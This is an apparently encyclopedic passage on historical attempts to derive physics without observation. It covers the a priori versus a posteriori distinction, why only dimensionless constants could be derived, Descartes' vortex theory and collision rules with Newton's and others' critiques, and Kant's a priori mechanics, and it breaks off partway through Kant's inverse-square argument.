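# Failed attempts to derive physics from pure reason

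## What it means to derive physics without observation

Physicists learn about nature through observation and experiment, but they and philosophers have long asked how much of physics a good enough reasoner could work out without either. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes tried to derive the laws of motion from the perfection of God. Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel made their own attempts, and in the 1930s the British astrophysicists Arthur Eddington and E. A. Milne tried to do the same for the constants and laws of modern physics. Most attempts at rationalist physics, meaning physics whose laws are supposed to follow from reason alone or from very general principles, have failed.

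The question has come back in writing about artificial intelligence, where some writers expect a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, to need very little observation. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Critics can cite the historical failures as evidence against this view, but the strength of that evidence depends on what each derivation started from and what it was meant to reach.

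### Reasoning with and without observation

A claim is a priori if someone can know it without relying on observation of how the world happens to be, and a posteriori if knowing it requires such observation. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, gives the truths of mathematics as the standard a priori examples and those of the natural sciences as the standard a posteriori ones. For example, it is a priori that a sphere of radius r in Euclidean geometry has a surface area of 4πr², and a posteriori that a stone dropped near the ground speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second.

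The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* explains that the distinction between a priori and a posteriori beliefs concerns what justifies them. Where a belief came from doesn't matter. An equation that came to a physicist in a dream is still a posteriori if only a measurement can give anyone a reason to believe it.

Every attempt to derive physics uses three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what the premises already contain, so true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, if gravity weakens as the square of the distance, a body at twice the distance feels a quarter of the pull. Induction generalises from observed cases. Isaac Newton says he used this method in the *General Scholium*, the essay that closes his *Principia* (Newton Project edition), inferring particular propositions from the phenomena and then making them general. Abduction proposes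 the explanation that would best account for a puzzling fact. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its computed path, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had put it. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist.

Only deduction carries certainty from premises to conclusion, and the conclusion contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. A derivation of physics by pure reason therefore needs premises that are a priori but still imply something about the actual world. Einstein doubted that mathematics could supply any. *On the Concept of Law in Physics* (Kiefer, 2014) quotes his remark that mathematical theorems are certain only insofar as they do not refer to reality.

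Most physicists now use the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they propose a hypothesis from any source, deduce its consequences and test them by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmology* entry describes a fierce quarrel over this method in the 1930s, when many scientists still held that a theory had to grow out of observations already collected. The method allows a theorist to start from theology or a taste for symmetry, because the test comes afterwards. The rationalist makes the larger claim that reasoning has already shown the theory to be true, before any test.

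### Law, constant and arrangement

Under Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force proportional to each mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. This dependence on mass and distance is the form of the law. The form doesn't determine the value of the constant G, which we need before we can use the law to calculate an actual force. Neither the form nor the constant determines the arrangement of the solar system, such as how many planets it has. A reasoner might hope to derive any of the three without observation, but the chances of success differ greatly among them.

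The form of the law of gravity looks the most promising to derive. Suppose that a body's influence spreads evenly in all directions, that nothing absorbs it on the way, and that space has three dimensions. The same total influence then crosses every sphere drawn around the body. Since the sphere's area grows as r², the influence per unit area shrinks as 1/r². (In a space of four dimensions, the same argument gives 1/r³.) The argument is good, but people know the number of dimensions from experience, and nobody knows in advance that gravity spreads without loss. Not all forces follow an inverse-square law. For example, the force that holds protons and neutrons together in a nucleus weakens much faster than 1/r².

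In the General Scholium, Newton instead based the inverse-square law on the observation that the planets' aphelia, the points of their orbits farthest from the Sun, stay fixed from one orbit to the next. Even a small departure from the inverse square would make them move noticeably. If the force falls off as 1/rᵖ, a planet on a nearly circular orbit moves through an angle of 180°/√(3 − p) between its nearest and farthest points. For p = 2 the angle is exactly 180° and the orbit closes on itself. For p = 2.01 it is about 180.9°, so the aphelion moves forward by about 1.8° per orbit, or 18° in a decade for the Earth.

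Mercury's aphelion shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity, in which the inverse-square law of gravity is only an approximation, accounts for the excess. Anyone who derived the exact law from pure reason would therefore have reached a false conclusion.

Constants are harder to derive, almost by definition. Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, defines the fundamental constants of a theory as the smallest set of parameters that the theory cannot explain, and infers that physicists can only measure them. No theory can therefore derive its own constants, but a deeper theory might, and the list of constants has changed over time for that reason. The speed of light was a fact about light alone until James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism tied it to the electric and magnetic properties of empty space. But physicists still had to measure those properties,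 and the rationalist hopes to do without measured numbers.

Newton himself thought it hopeless to derive how things are arranged. He counted six planets and wrote that gravity could keep them in their orbits but could not have placed them there, which he credited to an intelligent being. Astronomers have since added Uranus and Neptune without changing the law of gravity. Physicists make the same point by distinguishing laws, which describe how a system develops, from initial conditions, which describe the state it started in. In a speech that Kiefer quotes, the physicist Eugene Wigner called the clean separation of the two the surprising discovery of Newton's age.

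In *Theories of Everything and Hawking's Wave Function of the Universe*, Hartle estimates that a fairly coarse description of the visible universe at one moment would fill 10⁸¹ compact disks. The basic laws would fit on a single disk, along with the textbooks needed to read them. Hartle expects a complete theory to predict some very large-scale facts, such as the near-uniformity of the universe. But it would leave most particular facts, very probably including the number of planets, as what the physicist Murray Gell-Mann called frozen accidents, which are chance events with lasting consequences.

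### Why a derivable constant has to be a pure number

The gravitational constant G is about 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ in metres, kilograms and seconds, and about 2.357 × 10⁻⁹ if feet replace metres, although gravity itself is the same. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris, and nobody could have deduced from first principles how much metal its makers had used. Duff (2014) argues in *How fundamental are fundamental constants?* that the number of metres light travels in a second is likewise a conversion factor between two human units, no more fundamental than the number of fathoms in a nautical mile.

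Dimensionless constants avoid this problem because they are pure numbers, the same in every system of units. Physicists build them by combining quantities so that the units cancel. A usual choice for the strength of gravity is Gmₚ²/ħc, where mₚ is the mass of the proton, ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects and c is the speed of light. Uzan gives its value as about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The equivalent for electromagnetism is the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137.036 at low energy and somewhat larger in more energetic processes. Dividing the second constant by the first shows that two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times more strongly than they attract each other by gravity. Anyone who wants to derive "the strength of gravity" has to derive a dimensionless number such as Gmₚ²/ħc.

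Uzan counts 22 constants in general relativity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Three of them fix the units, which leaves 19 pure numbers, and including neutrino masses adds at least seven more. In their *Trialogue on the number of fundamental constants*, Duff, Lev Okun and Gabriele Veneziano could not agree whether none, three or two of the constants with units are fundamental. Their dispute doesn't matter here, because on all three views a speed's value in metres per second depends on the length of the metre.

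Measurements of the fine-structure constant provide a severe test of any claim to have derived it. Uzan reports two recent atom-recoil measurements of the constant's inverse, 137.035999206 and 137.035999046. They differ by far more than their stated errors allow, but their first nine digits are the same. A formula that reproduced all nine would be hard to dismiss, but matching only two or three could easily be luck.

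A constant is not necessarily derivable just because it is a pure number. The number of planets in the solar system is also a pure number, but it is an accident of how the solar system formed. The fine-structure constant, about 1/137.036, could be just as accidental.

### How much looking the claim allows

Some claims to derive physics allow no observation at all, and Eddington's was about the purest of these. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) describes how Eddington imagined an intelligence that knew nothing of our universe except the system of thought by which human minds interpret their sensations. It would infer the existence and properties of radium, he wrote, "but not the dimensions of the earth". So even Eddington did not claim to derive how matter is arranged. One could also object that how human minds work is itself a fact about the world, which people learn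 by observation.

In a more modest version of the claim, the reasoner also has a few everyday observations: things fall, solid bodies keep their shape, the Sun rises. But such observations often cannot distinguish rival laws. The computational physicist who writes as titotal asks, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, why someone who has only watched things fall should prefer 1/r² to 1/r³. Lifting a stone by a metre increases its distance from the Earth's centre by about one part in 6.4 million. Its weight then drops by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law, and by nearly five under an inverse-cube law. Nobody can see that difference by eye, and more reasoning would not reveal it. Newton could tell the laws apart because he had observations of the planets, whose distances from the Sun vary enough to make the difference measurable.

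The claim with the best record starts from general principles that physicists have drawn from experiment. One is that all bodies fall with the same acceleration under gravity, which Hartle calls a cornerstone of general relativity. By bouncing laser pulses off reflectors on the Moon, astronomers have confirmed that the Earth and the Moon fall towards the Sun at the same rate, to within a few parts in a trillion. A theorist who starts from this principle can then work for years without touching an instrument. Much of that work is pure thought, but its premise comes from observation. Kiefer thinks that without principles of symmetry it would be almost impossible to pick the right equations from the immense number that are mathematically possible.

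People who argue about the power of reason in physics tend to conflate these claims. A successful derivation from well-tested principles shows how much physicists can infer from existing observations, but it is weak evidence that they could have reached the same result without them.

### How a derivation goes wrong

A mistake in the algebra can ruin any derivation, but a second reader can find it without making any observations. A few invented cases show how a derivation can fail even when its algebra is correct.

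A valid deduction can lead to a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Suppose a scholar assumes that a lamp's light spreads evenly and that none is lost on the way, and concludes that the lamp will look a quarter as bright from twenty metres as from ten. The scholar's town is foggy, and the fog blocks half the remaining light every ten metres, so the measured figure is an eighth. The measurement shows that a premise is wrong but not which one, and the scholar may spend years doubting the geometry before considering the fog.

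Even true premises may permit more than one theory, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose a reasoner who has never handled a spring knows that it exerts no force at its natural length, resists stretching and squeezing equally, and resists more the further it is stretched or squeezed. The reasoner concludes that the force is proportional to the displacement, F = −kx. But F = −kx³ also meets all of those conditions. Ruling it out by assuming that nature follows the simpler formula adds a premise that itself needs defending. An experiment could distinguish the two, since doubling the stretch would double the force under the first formula and multiply it by eight under the second.

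The third fault is after-the-fact fitting, in which a theorist adjusts a derivation until it yields a value already known. Suppose experimenters have measured some pure number as 24. A theorist trying to explain it might note that spacetime has four dimensions and that four things can be ordered in 24 ways. If the measurement had been 27, the theorist could have cubed the number of spatial dimensions instead. The argument about orderings might even be correct, but its agreement with the measurement is very weak evidence for it, because the theorist would have kept looking until some argument agreed. A correct value for a second number, published before anyone had measured it, would be much stronger evidence.

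## Descartes' vortex theory of the planets

In 1644 René Descartes published the *Principles of Philosophy*, one of the most ambitious attempts to derive physics from first principles. The book begins with proofs that God and the soul exist, then moves on to the laws of motion, the planets and the Earth. Descartes thought this was the proper order. In a 1638 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Physics*, he complained that Galileo had "built without foundations" because he had explained a few particular effects without considering the first causes of nature.

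Descartes concluded that a vortex, a vast whirlpool of invisible matter, carries the planets around the Sun. When Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687, most astronomers on the Continent accepted vortices as the cause of gravity, according to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (Nauenberg, 2015). Able mathematicians were still repairing the theory in the 1730s.

### From matter to whirlpools

Descartes started from a definition of matter as extension in length, breadth and depth. He reasoned that a stone can lose its colour, warmth and even hardness and still be a body, but it cannot stop taking up room. Since space has the same three dimensions, he concluded that wherever there is space there is matter, and that a vacuum is a contradiction in terms. If God emptied a jar completely, he argued, its sides would be touching, because any distance between them would have to be the extension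 of something.

In a world without gaps, a body can move only if a second body gets out of its way, and a third makes room for the second. The chain must end with a body filling the place the first one left, so all motion runs in closed loops. Descartes supposed that God divided matter into equal portions and set them circling. As the portions broke and rubbed against each other, they produced three kinds of matter. Very fine debris formed the Sun and stars, small globules filled the heavens, and coarse lumps formed bodies such as the Earth. The result was a universe of adjoining vortices, with our Sun at the centre of one.

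A circling body tends to fly outwards, as a stone in a sling does. In Descartes' theory, a planet settles in the band of the vortex where its outward tendency equals that of the globules around it. It moves outwards if its tendency is stronger than theirs and inwards if it is weaker. Descartes explained falling stones in the same way, by fine matter that circles the Earth and pushes coarser matter down as it moves outwards.

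The theory also helped him with the Church, which had condemned Galileo in 1633 for teaching that the Earth moves. Descartes defined motion as a change in a body's immediate neighbours. Since the Earth keeps the same neighbours while the vortex carries it around the Sun, he could say that it does not move.

Descartes had the idea of the vortices years before he presented them in the *Principles* as a consequence of what matter is. *Waterworld: Descartes' Vortical Celestial Mechanics* (2019) traces them to work on hydrostatics and optics that he began in 1619, under the influence of the Dutch natural philosopher Isaac Beeckman.

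### The collision rules

Descartes derived his laws of motion from the nature of God. He reasoned that a perfect being does not change, so God preserves the same total quantity of motion in matter that he gave it at the creation. Descartes also held that a body stays in its present state unless something acts on it, and that motion, left to itself, continues in a straight line. Newton later combined these two ideas in his first law.

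One of Descartes' arguments for his laws of motion was that rest is the opposite of motion and nothing tends by its own nature towards its opposite, a principle he borrowed from medieval philosophy. This a priori argument led him very close to the true law of inertia, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Galileo and Beeckman had come near it before him.

Descartes did worse with collisions. He measured a body's motion by its size times its speed, ignoring direction, so a body of size 3 and speed 5 and another of size 2 and speed 4 have a total of 23. He said this total never changes. He worked out seven rules for head-on collisions from this principle and some assumptions about how bodies resist each other. The fourth rule is that a smaller body can never move a larger one at rest, however fast the smaller one is moving.

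Suppose a body of mass 1 and speed 1 strikes a resting body of mass 2. According to Descartes, the small body rebounds at speed 1 and the large one stays put, which keeps the total of mass times speed at 1. If the bodies are perfectly elastic, so that they bounce without losing energy, the small one actually rebounds at 1/3 and the large one moves off at 2/3. Descartes' total then rises from 1 to 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/3. Mass times velocity is conserved if backward motion counts as negative, since −1/3 + 4/3 = 1.

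The rules also contradict each other. Under the fifth rule, a larger body that strikes a smaller one at rest carries it along, and the two continue at the same speed. To an observer on a boat keeping pace with the small body in the collision above, the small body is at rest and the large one approaches it, so the fifth rule applies and the bodies should stay together. But an observer on the shore would apply the fourth rule to the same collision and expect the bodies to separate.

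Christiaan Huygens, the leading Dutch physicist of the next generation, used this boat thought experiment in the 1650s to find the correct rules for elastic collisions. Christopher Wren found the same rules, John Wallis worked out what happens when bodies do not bounce, and all three published their results in 1669. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz later added that Descartes' rules make absurd jumps. Under these rules, a body of size 1 rebounds at full speed if it hits a resting body of size 1.01, but continues forward at about half speed if it hits one of size 0.99.

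Leibniz and Huygens found these faults largely by reasoning, which can show that a theory is inconsistent without any new measurement. But to replace Descartes' rules, Huygens also needed a premise that people know from experience, that collisions on a steadily moving boat go exactly as they do on shore.

Descartes knew that his rules of collision looked wrong, but he defended them in a way that let him dismiss almost any observation against them. He said they hold only for perfectly hard bodies isolated from all others, and no such bodies exist in a world filled with matter. In the French edition of 1647, he added that his demonstrations were so certain that we should trust reason over our senses even if experience seemed to show the opposite.

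### Newton's calculation and its error

Descartes never worked out how fast the different parts of a vortex should turn, and he had little reason to. Smeenk explains in *Cosmology and Physical Astronomy in Newton's General Scholium* that, in Descartes' theory, neighbouring vortices push on ours, so Descartes did not expect exact regularities in the planets' motions to last. But Johannes Kepler had found such regularities in the observations. One of them, now known as Kepler's third law, is that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun.

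At the end of Book II of *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton calculated what a vortex would do. He assumed that the friction between two layers of fluid is proportional to the rate at which they slide past each other, which *World without Viscosity* (2026) identifies as the original form of the modern law of viscosity. He then imagined a solid sphere, representing the Sun, spinning in an unlimited fluid and dragging it around.

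Newton divided the fluid into thin concentric shells. A shell turns steadily only if the shell inside it drags it forward as hard as the shell outside holds it back. The friction on a shell of radius r is proportional to its area, which grows as r², times the sliding rate, which is r dω/dr, where ω is the angular speed. So r³ dω/dr must be the same at every distance, which means that ω falls as 1/r² and the period grows as r².

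This calculation contains a mistake, which the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli pointed out in 1730. Newton balanced the forces on each shell when he should have balanced the torques (force multiplied by distance from the axis). The same force has more turning effect on a larger shell, just as a long spanner turns a bolt more easily than a short one. The extra factor of r makes r⁴ dω/dr the constant quantity, so the period grows as r³.

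| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Observed period | Newton's vortex (r²) | Corrected vortex (r³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.9 years | 27 years | 141 years |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.5 years | 91 years | 868 years |

The correction therefore makes things worse for Descartes. Smeenk judges that the mistake undermines Newton's argument entirely, but adds that later work in fluid mechanics found no stable vortex around a spinning sphere in the kind of fluid Newton considered. Newton's argument fails as a proof against all vortices, but a vortex that never becomes stable cannot carry planets either.

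Descartes' followers, the Cartesians, had a better reply available. Both results assume that the fluid is the same everywhere. Newton conceded that the periods would come closer to Kepler's if the fluid became less viscous further out, though he thought this unlikely. With the torques balanced correctly, matching Kepler's periods would require the viscosity to fall as the 3/2 power of the distance, so that the fluid at Saturn would be about a thirtieth as viscous as the fluid at the Earth. Descartes' principles allow this but don't imply it, so a Cartesian who adopted the figure would have been taking it from Kepler.

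### Uneven speeds and comets

Another argument in the *Principia* does not depend on the faulty calculation. Kepler had found that a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. A stream moves faster where its channel is narrower. Mars's orbit is off-centre, so the gap between the orbits of Venus and Mars is about one and a half times as wide on one side of the Sun as on the other.

Newton reasoned that the fluid carrying the Earth through this gap must change speed in the same ratio. Seen from the Earth, the Sun would then move against the stars by more than 70 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) a day at one time of year and by less than 48 at another. The real figures at those times are about 58 and 60, so the actual variation is far smaller and in the opposite direction.

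Newton added that a planet would need the same density as the fluid around it, since a denser body would spiral outwards and a lighter one inwards. A vortex would also slow down as its inner parts passed their motion to the outer parts, so something would have to keep driving the Sun's rotation.

Comets were harder still for the Cartesians to explain. They cut across the planets' orbits at steep angles, and some, like the comet of 1664, go around the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. A current strong enough to carry Jupiter ought to sweep a comet along with it. If every comet had its own vortex, those vortices would repeatedly cut through the one that carries the planets. Newton showed that the Sun's inverse-square attraction could account for the path of the bright comet of 1680–81.

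The Scottish astronomer David Gregory put this objection to Leibniz's version of the theory in 1702. Leibniz replied that ripples from two stones cross on a pond without disturbing each other. Smeenk rightly considers the reply weak. Ripples can cross because the water itself hardly travels, but the fluid in a vortex has to travel with the comet it carries.

Newton also argued that any fluid filling the heavens would slow the planets and comets, and astronomers saw no sign of slowing. But in 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that a body moving through an ideal fluid with no viscosity would experience no drag, a result that *World without Viscosity* describes as contrary to all experience of real fluids. A Cartesian could therefore have answered Newton by proposing that a frictionless fluid fills space, although the Sun's rotation could not have driven a vortex in it.

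### What the vortices explained

All the planets orbit the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, as we would expect if a single vortex carried them. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, allows a planet to orbit in any plane and in either direction. Newton later credited the arrangement to God, but Leibniz had already objected in a 1690 letter to Huygens that it was not good philosophy to do so when a more immediate cause was available.

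Leibniz had a point about the planets' shared direction and plane. Astronomers now think that the planets formed in a rotating disc of gas and dust and got both from it. Swirling matter is therefore a good explanation of how the planets got their motions, but not of what holds them in their orbits today.

The Cartesian theory's other advantage was that bodies acted on each other only by touching. Newton's theory seemed to let the Sun pull on the Earth across empty space. Newton told the clergyman Richard Bentley that such unmediated action was "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he left the cause of gravity open. General relativity has since removed the instantaneous pull, so the Cartesians were right to be suspicious of it.

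But the Cartesians overrated how well they understood pushing. Nauenberg reports that Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, an early French supporter of Newton, replied that Cartesian impulsion, or pushing, was no more intelligible than Newtonian attraction. Whether a cause seems intelligible depends partly on what people are used to.

### Repairs by Huygens, Leibniz and Bernoulli

Some of the theory's problems were clear without any astronomy. A vortex around the Earth's axis would push things towards the axis, not the centre, so a stone dropped at a latitude of 45 degrees would fall at 45 degrees to the vertical. Huygens therefore supposed that the matter around the Earth circles in all directions at once, producing a combined push towards the centre. The historian of science William Whewell lists other attempted solutions, including one by Claude Perrault, whose vortex turned faster further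 out.

Huygens accepted Newton's inverse-square force between the Sun and the planets, and rejected only the claim that every piece of matter attracts every other. Some Cartesians tried experiments instead, spinning large barrels filled with small particles, but the particles did not behave as the *Principles* predicted.

Leibniz published his repair of the vortex theory in 1689. He divided a planet's motion into a circulation around the Sun, which the vortex supplies, and a movement towards or away from it. The speed of circulation is inversely proportional to distance from the Sun, so a planet circles half as fast at twice the distance. Each planet therefore sweeps out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler had found. From the elliptical shape of the orbit, Leibniz derived an inverse-square attraction.

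Leibniz said that he had done this before reading the *Principia*. Nick accepts his word in a study of the Continental rivals to Newton's theory, *Kontinentale Gegenmodelle zu Newtons Gravitationstheorie* (2001), while Smeenk thinks that Newton's editor Roger Cotes was right to doubt it. Either way, Leibniz took the ellipses from Kepler, so his inverse-square law came from astronomy and not from the properties of a vortex. He even remarked that a planet in such a fluid moves as if it were in a vacuum, which would mean that the fluid explains nothing about the planet's path.

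The repair also ran into a contradiction, which Maupertuis pressed and Bernoulli repeated. Each planet obeys Kepler's second law only if the fluid's speed falls as 1/r, where r is the distance from the Sun, but the planets together obey his third law only if it falls as 1/√r. The fluid at Jupiter's distance would therefore have to move at both 19 per cent and 44 per cent of the Earth's speed, which is impossible.

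Bernoulli raised another difficulty in a 1734 essay. The Sun turns once in about 25½ days, but if the vortex followed Kepler's third law down to the Sun's surface, the matter there would go around in less than three hours. He proposed keeping the vortices but adding a stream of matter flowing towards the centre, which would replace Newton's attraction. The Academy of Sciences in Paris had doubled its prize that year, and he shared it with his son Daniel.

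In the same essay Bernoulli mocked another theorist for multiplying vortices at will, and compared him to the ancient astronomers who added a new circle for every irregularity. But Bernoulli's own stream of matter was the same kind of addition. After 1687 the Cartesians knew which results they had to reach, and each adjusted the hidden fluid until it produced some of those results.

### The shape of the Earth and Halley's comet

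The Earth's shape offered a test whose result nobody knew in advance. A spinning Earth should bulge at the equator. Newton treated it as a uniform fluid and imagined two channels of water, one from the pole to the centre and the other from the equator to the centre. He calculated that the water would balance only if the equatorial channel were longer by one part in 229, or about 17 miles. Huygens did not believe that the parts of the Earth attract each other, so he included only the effect of rotation and got one part in 578, or about 7 miles. The astronomers Gian Domenico and Jacques Cassini had concluded from surveys in France that the Earth is instead elongated at the poles, like a lemon.

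Measuring the length of a degree of latitude in widely separated places could settle the question, since on a flattened Earth a degree is longer near the poles. The Paris Academy sent one expedition to Peru and another, led by Maupertuis and the mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut, to Lapland in 1736. The Lapland party found that the Earth is flattened, and the Peru party confirmed this when it reported some ten years after setting out.

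Nick explains that Bernoulli's prize essay of 1734 relied on an elongated Earth, so its argument failed within a few years, when measurements showed that the Earth is flattened. The result did less damage to vortex theories in general, because Huygens had explained gravity by whirling matter and predicted a flattened Earth. Measuring the Earth cannot refute a theory that can accommodate both shapes.

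By modern measurements, the Earth's radius is about 13 miles, or one part in 298, greater at the equator than at the poles. This difference lies between the predictions of Newton and Huygens. It is smaller than Newton predicted mainly because the Earth is denser towards its centre. Clairaut showed in 1743 that Newton's own theory gives a smaller bulge for such a body.

Voltaire teased Maupertuis for going to such dreary places to confirm what Newton knew without leaving home. Newton had worked out the shape of the Earth at his desk, but he used measurements of its size, its rotation and the strength of gravity. His assumption that the Earth had uniform density still made the bulge about 30 per cent too large.

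The return of Halley's comet provided a more precise test. In 1696 Edmond Halley told the Royal Society that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single body, next due around 1758 or 1759. Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. They predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

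Halley's comet travels in the opposite direction to the planets, through the region where the vortex should have been strongest, yet it returned on the schedule Clairaut had computed from gravity alone. No vortex theorist had a method for predicting the date. By then, few Cartesians were left to convince. D'Alembert had already written in 1751 that there was no good reason to insist that bodies act only by contact.

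### Where the derivation broke

Descartes knew that his principles left much undecided. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he wrote that they were so simple and general that he could usually see several ways of deducing a particular effect from them. The only way he knew to find the right one was to look for experiments whose results would differ depending on which was correct. In the *Principles* he compared nature to a clock, since two clocks can keep the same time with different wheels inside. He also admitted that reason alone could not determine the sizes and speeds of the parts of matter, because God could have arranged them in countless ways and only experience could show which he had chosen.

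Descartes gave up any claim to derive the arrangement of the heavens, along with most of the numbers. He still claimed to derive the laws, but that derivation had already gone wrong at its first premise, that matter is nothing but extension. This was a definition, and a definition of "body" cannot settle whether some regions of space contain nothing that pushes or resists. When Evangelista Torricelli's experiments with mercury produced an apparently empty space at the top of a glass tube, Descartes could say that fine matter had entered through the pores of the glass.

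The premise about God failed in a different way, because even if God's constancy guarantees that some quantity of motion stays the same, it doesn't determine which one. The candidates include Descartes' size times speed, mass times velocity, and mass times the square of the speed, which Leibniz favoured partly on metaphysical grounds of his own. In the elastic collision between masses 1 and 2, mass times the square of the speed stays at 1, since 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = 1, and mass times velocity is also conserved, but Descartes' quantity changes. Physicists had to study colliding bodies to find out which quantities are conserved.

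Newton inferred the inverse-square law from the motions of the planets, although Kant later argued that it could be known a priori. Descartes inferred his law of inertia and his collision rules from the unchanging nature of God, and was equally sure of both. The law of inertia was nearly right, but the collision rules were mostly wrong, and he could not have discovered this from his reasoning alone.

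## Kant on geometry and mechanics as known a priori

Descartes had based the laws of motion on the nature of God. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) wanted laws that were just as certain but looked for their source in the human mind. He argued that we can perceive and think about objects only in certain ways, so we can know some truths about everything we will ever perceive before we observe it. He counted Euclid's geometry and three laws of mechanics among these truths.

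Kant knew the physics of his day well. *Kant's Philosophy of Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits him with explaining in 1755 how the solar system could have formed from a scattered cloud of matter, and with realising that the tides slow the Earth's rotation. Thirty years later he asked what justifies physicists in being certain of anything.

### The synthetic a priori

Kant called a claim analytic if we can establish it just by spelling out its concepts, as with the claim that all bodies are extended. The claim that all bodies are heavy is synthetic, because the concept of a body does not contain weight. Most synthetic claims are a posteriori, or known from experience. People learned that bodies are heavy by lifting them. A synthetic a priori claim says something about the world, not just about the meanings of words, yet we can know it without relying on observation.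 Rationalist physics needs premises of this kind.

Geometry was Kant's best example of a priori knowledge. Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The concept of a figure with three straight sides doesn't contain this fact, and nobody thinks we need to measure triangles to check it. Kant thought we know it because we draw a triangle in the imagination and see that the same would hold for any other. He called this constructing the concept in pure intuition, where "intuition" means a direct presentation of an object.

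To explain how we can learn about fields or planets from an imagined triangle, Kant argued that space is the form of our outer experience, meaning the way we perceive anything outside ourselves. We cannot picture an object without placing it somewhere. If the mind supplies the spatial form, whatever is true of that form is true of everything we can perceive. Similarly, someone with a roll of black-and-white film knows in advance that none of the photographs will contain red.

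The comparison also shows a limit of the argument. The photographer knows something about the photographs, but nothing about the colours of the things in front of the camera. Kant accepted this limit and held that geometry applies to things as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves.

The weak point in Kant's argument is the step from space in general to Euclidean space. Even if we must perceive objects in some space, it doesn't follow that the angles of every triangle in it add up to exactly 180 degrees. Kant relied on what we can visualise, which is not precise enough to distinguish an angle sum of 180 degrees from one of 180.0001 degrees.

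### Three laws from the concept of matter

Kant applied these ideas to physics in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786). He held that the basic laws of a science had to be certain a priori. Since chemists had only laws learned from experience, he called chemistry a systematic art rather than a science.

Kant admitted one empirical concept, that of matter, which he defined as the movable in space. He promised to take nothing else from experience and to work out what must be true of anything that fits the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a dilemma. If "matter" means only whatever we can perceive outside us, it is hard to see what is empirical about the concept. If it means something more specific, such as a thing that moves and keeps other things out of the space it fills, we cannot know a priori that everything we encounter will fit the concept.

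Kant's first law of mechanics is that the total quantity of matter never changes. He started from a principle of his general philosophy, that substance is neither created nor destroyed. He then argued that the quantity of matter in a body is the number of its movable parts, and that each part is a substance, so the number of parts in the world stays the same. His second law, which he treated as the law of inertia, is that every change in matter has an external cause. He reasoned that every change has some cause, and that matter has no thoughts or desires that could change it from within.

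His third law is that action and reaction are equal. Newton had appealed to experience for it, and Kant thought he could do better. His proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever one body acts on another, the second also acts on the first.
2. Bodies act on each other by changing each other's motion, and motion is a change in their spatial relation.
3. This change is mutual. If body A comes closer to body B, then B comes closer to A by the same amount, so we have no reason to credit the motion to A alone.
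4. We must therefore give both bodies the same quantity of motion. Since quantity of motion is mass times speed, we divide the speed of approach between them in inverse proportion to their masses.
5. When the bodies collide, these equal and opposite motions cancel, so each body has acted on the other exactly as much as the other has acted on it.

Suppose a lump of clay of mass 1 moves at speed 3 towards a lump of mass 2 at rest on a table. Kant gives the first lump a speed of 2, and gives the second lump and the table a speed of 1 in the opposite direction. Each lump then has a quantity of motion of 2. When they collide, both lumps stop, but the table continues to move at speed 1. To someone standing by the table, the two lumps therefore move off together at speed 1, which is correct.

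The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which the third doesn't justify. The third step shows only that A and B approach each other equally in distance. Dividing the motion on that basis would give each lump a speed of 1.5, and the lumps would then move off at 1.5. Dividing it so that each has the same mass times speed squared would give about 1.24. Both divisions treat the lumps equally. Kant needed the lumps to have equal mass times speed, a quantity physicists already knew from Wallis's work on collisions. Kant noticed that he seemed to be reasoning in a circle, since he measured matter by its motion and motion by the amount of matter. He replied that only one of the two statements was a definition.

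Kant concluded that any body, however massive, must move when another body hits it, however small or slow. Descartes had derived the opposite, that a smaller body can never move a larger one at rest. They also disagreed about action at a distance. Descartes' definition of matter left no empty space for a force to cross, while Kant argued that matter could not exist unless its parts attracted each other directly through empty space. He reasoned that matter would scatter to infinity if its parts only repelled each other, and collapse to a point if they only attracted each other. Kant was right about the collision, but both men thought they had proved their conclusions by reason, so feeling that they had a proof was no guide to who was right.

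### The inverse-square argument

Kant also argued that attraction must weaken as the square of the distance, because it spreads over larger and larger spheres, as light does. He thought the repulsive force by which matter keeps other matter out has to fill a volume instead, so it should weaken as 1/r³. When two parts of matter come closer together, their repulsion therefore grows faster than their attraction and eventually stops them. If the attraction is a/r² and the repulsion is b/r³, the two balance at r = b/a. Kant hoped this balance would explain why a body fills its space to a definite degree.

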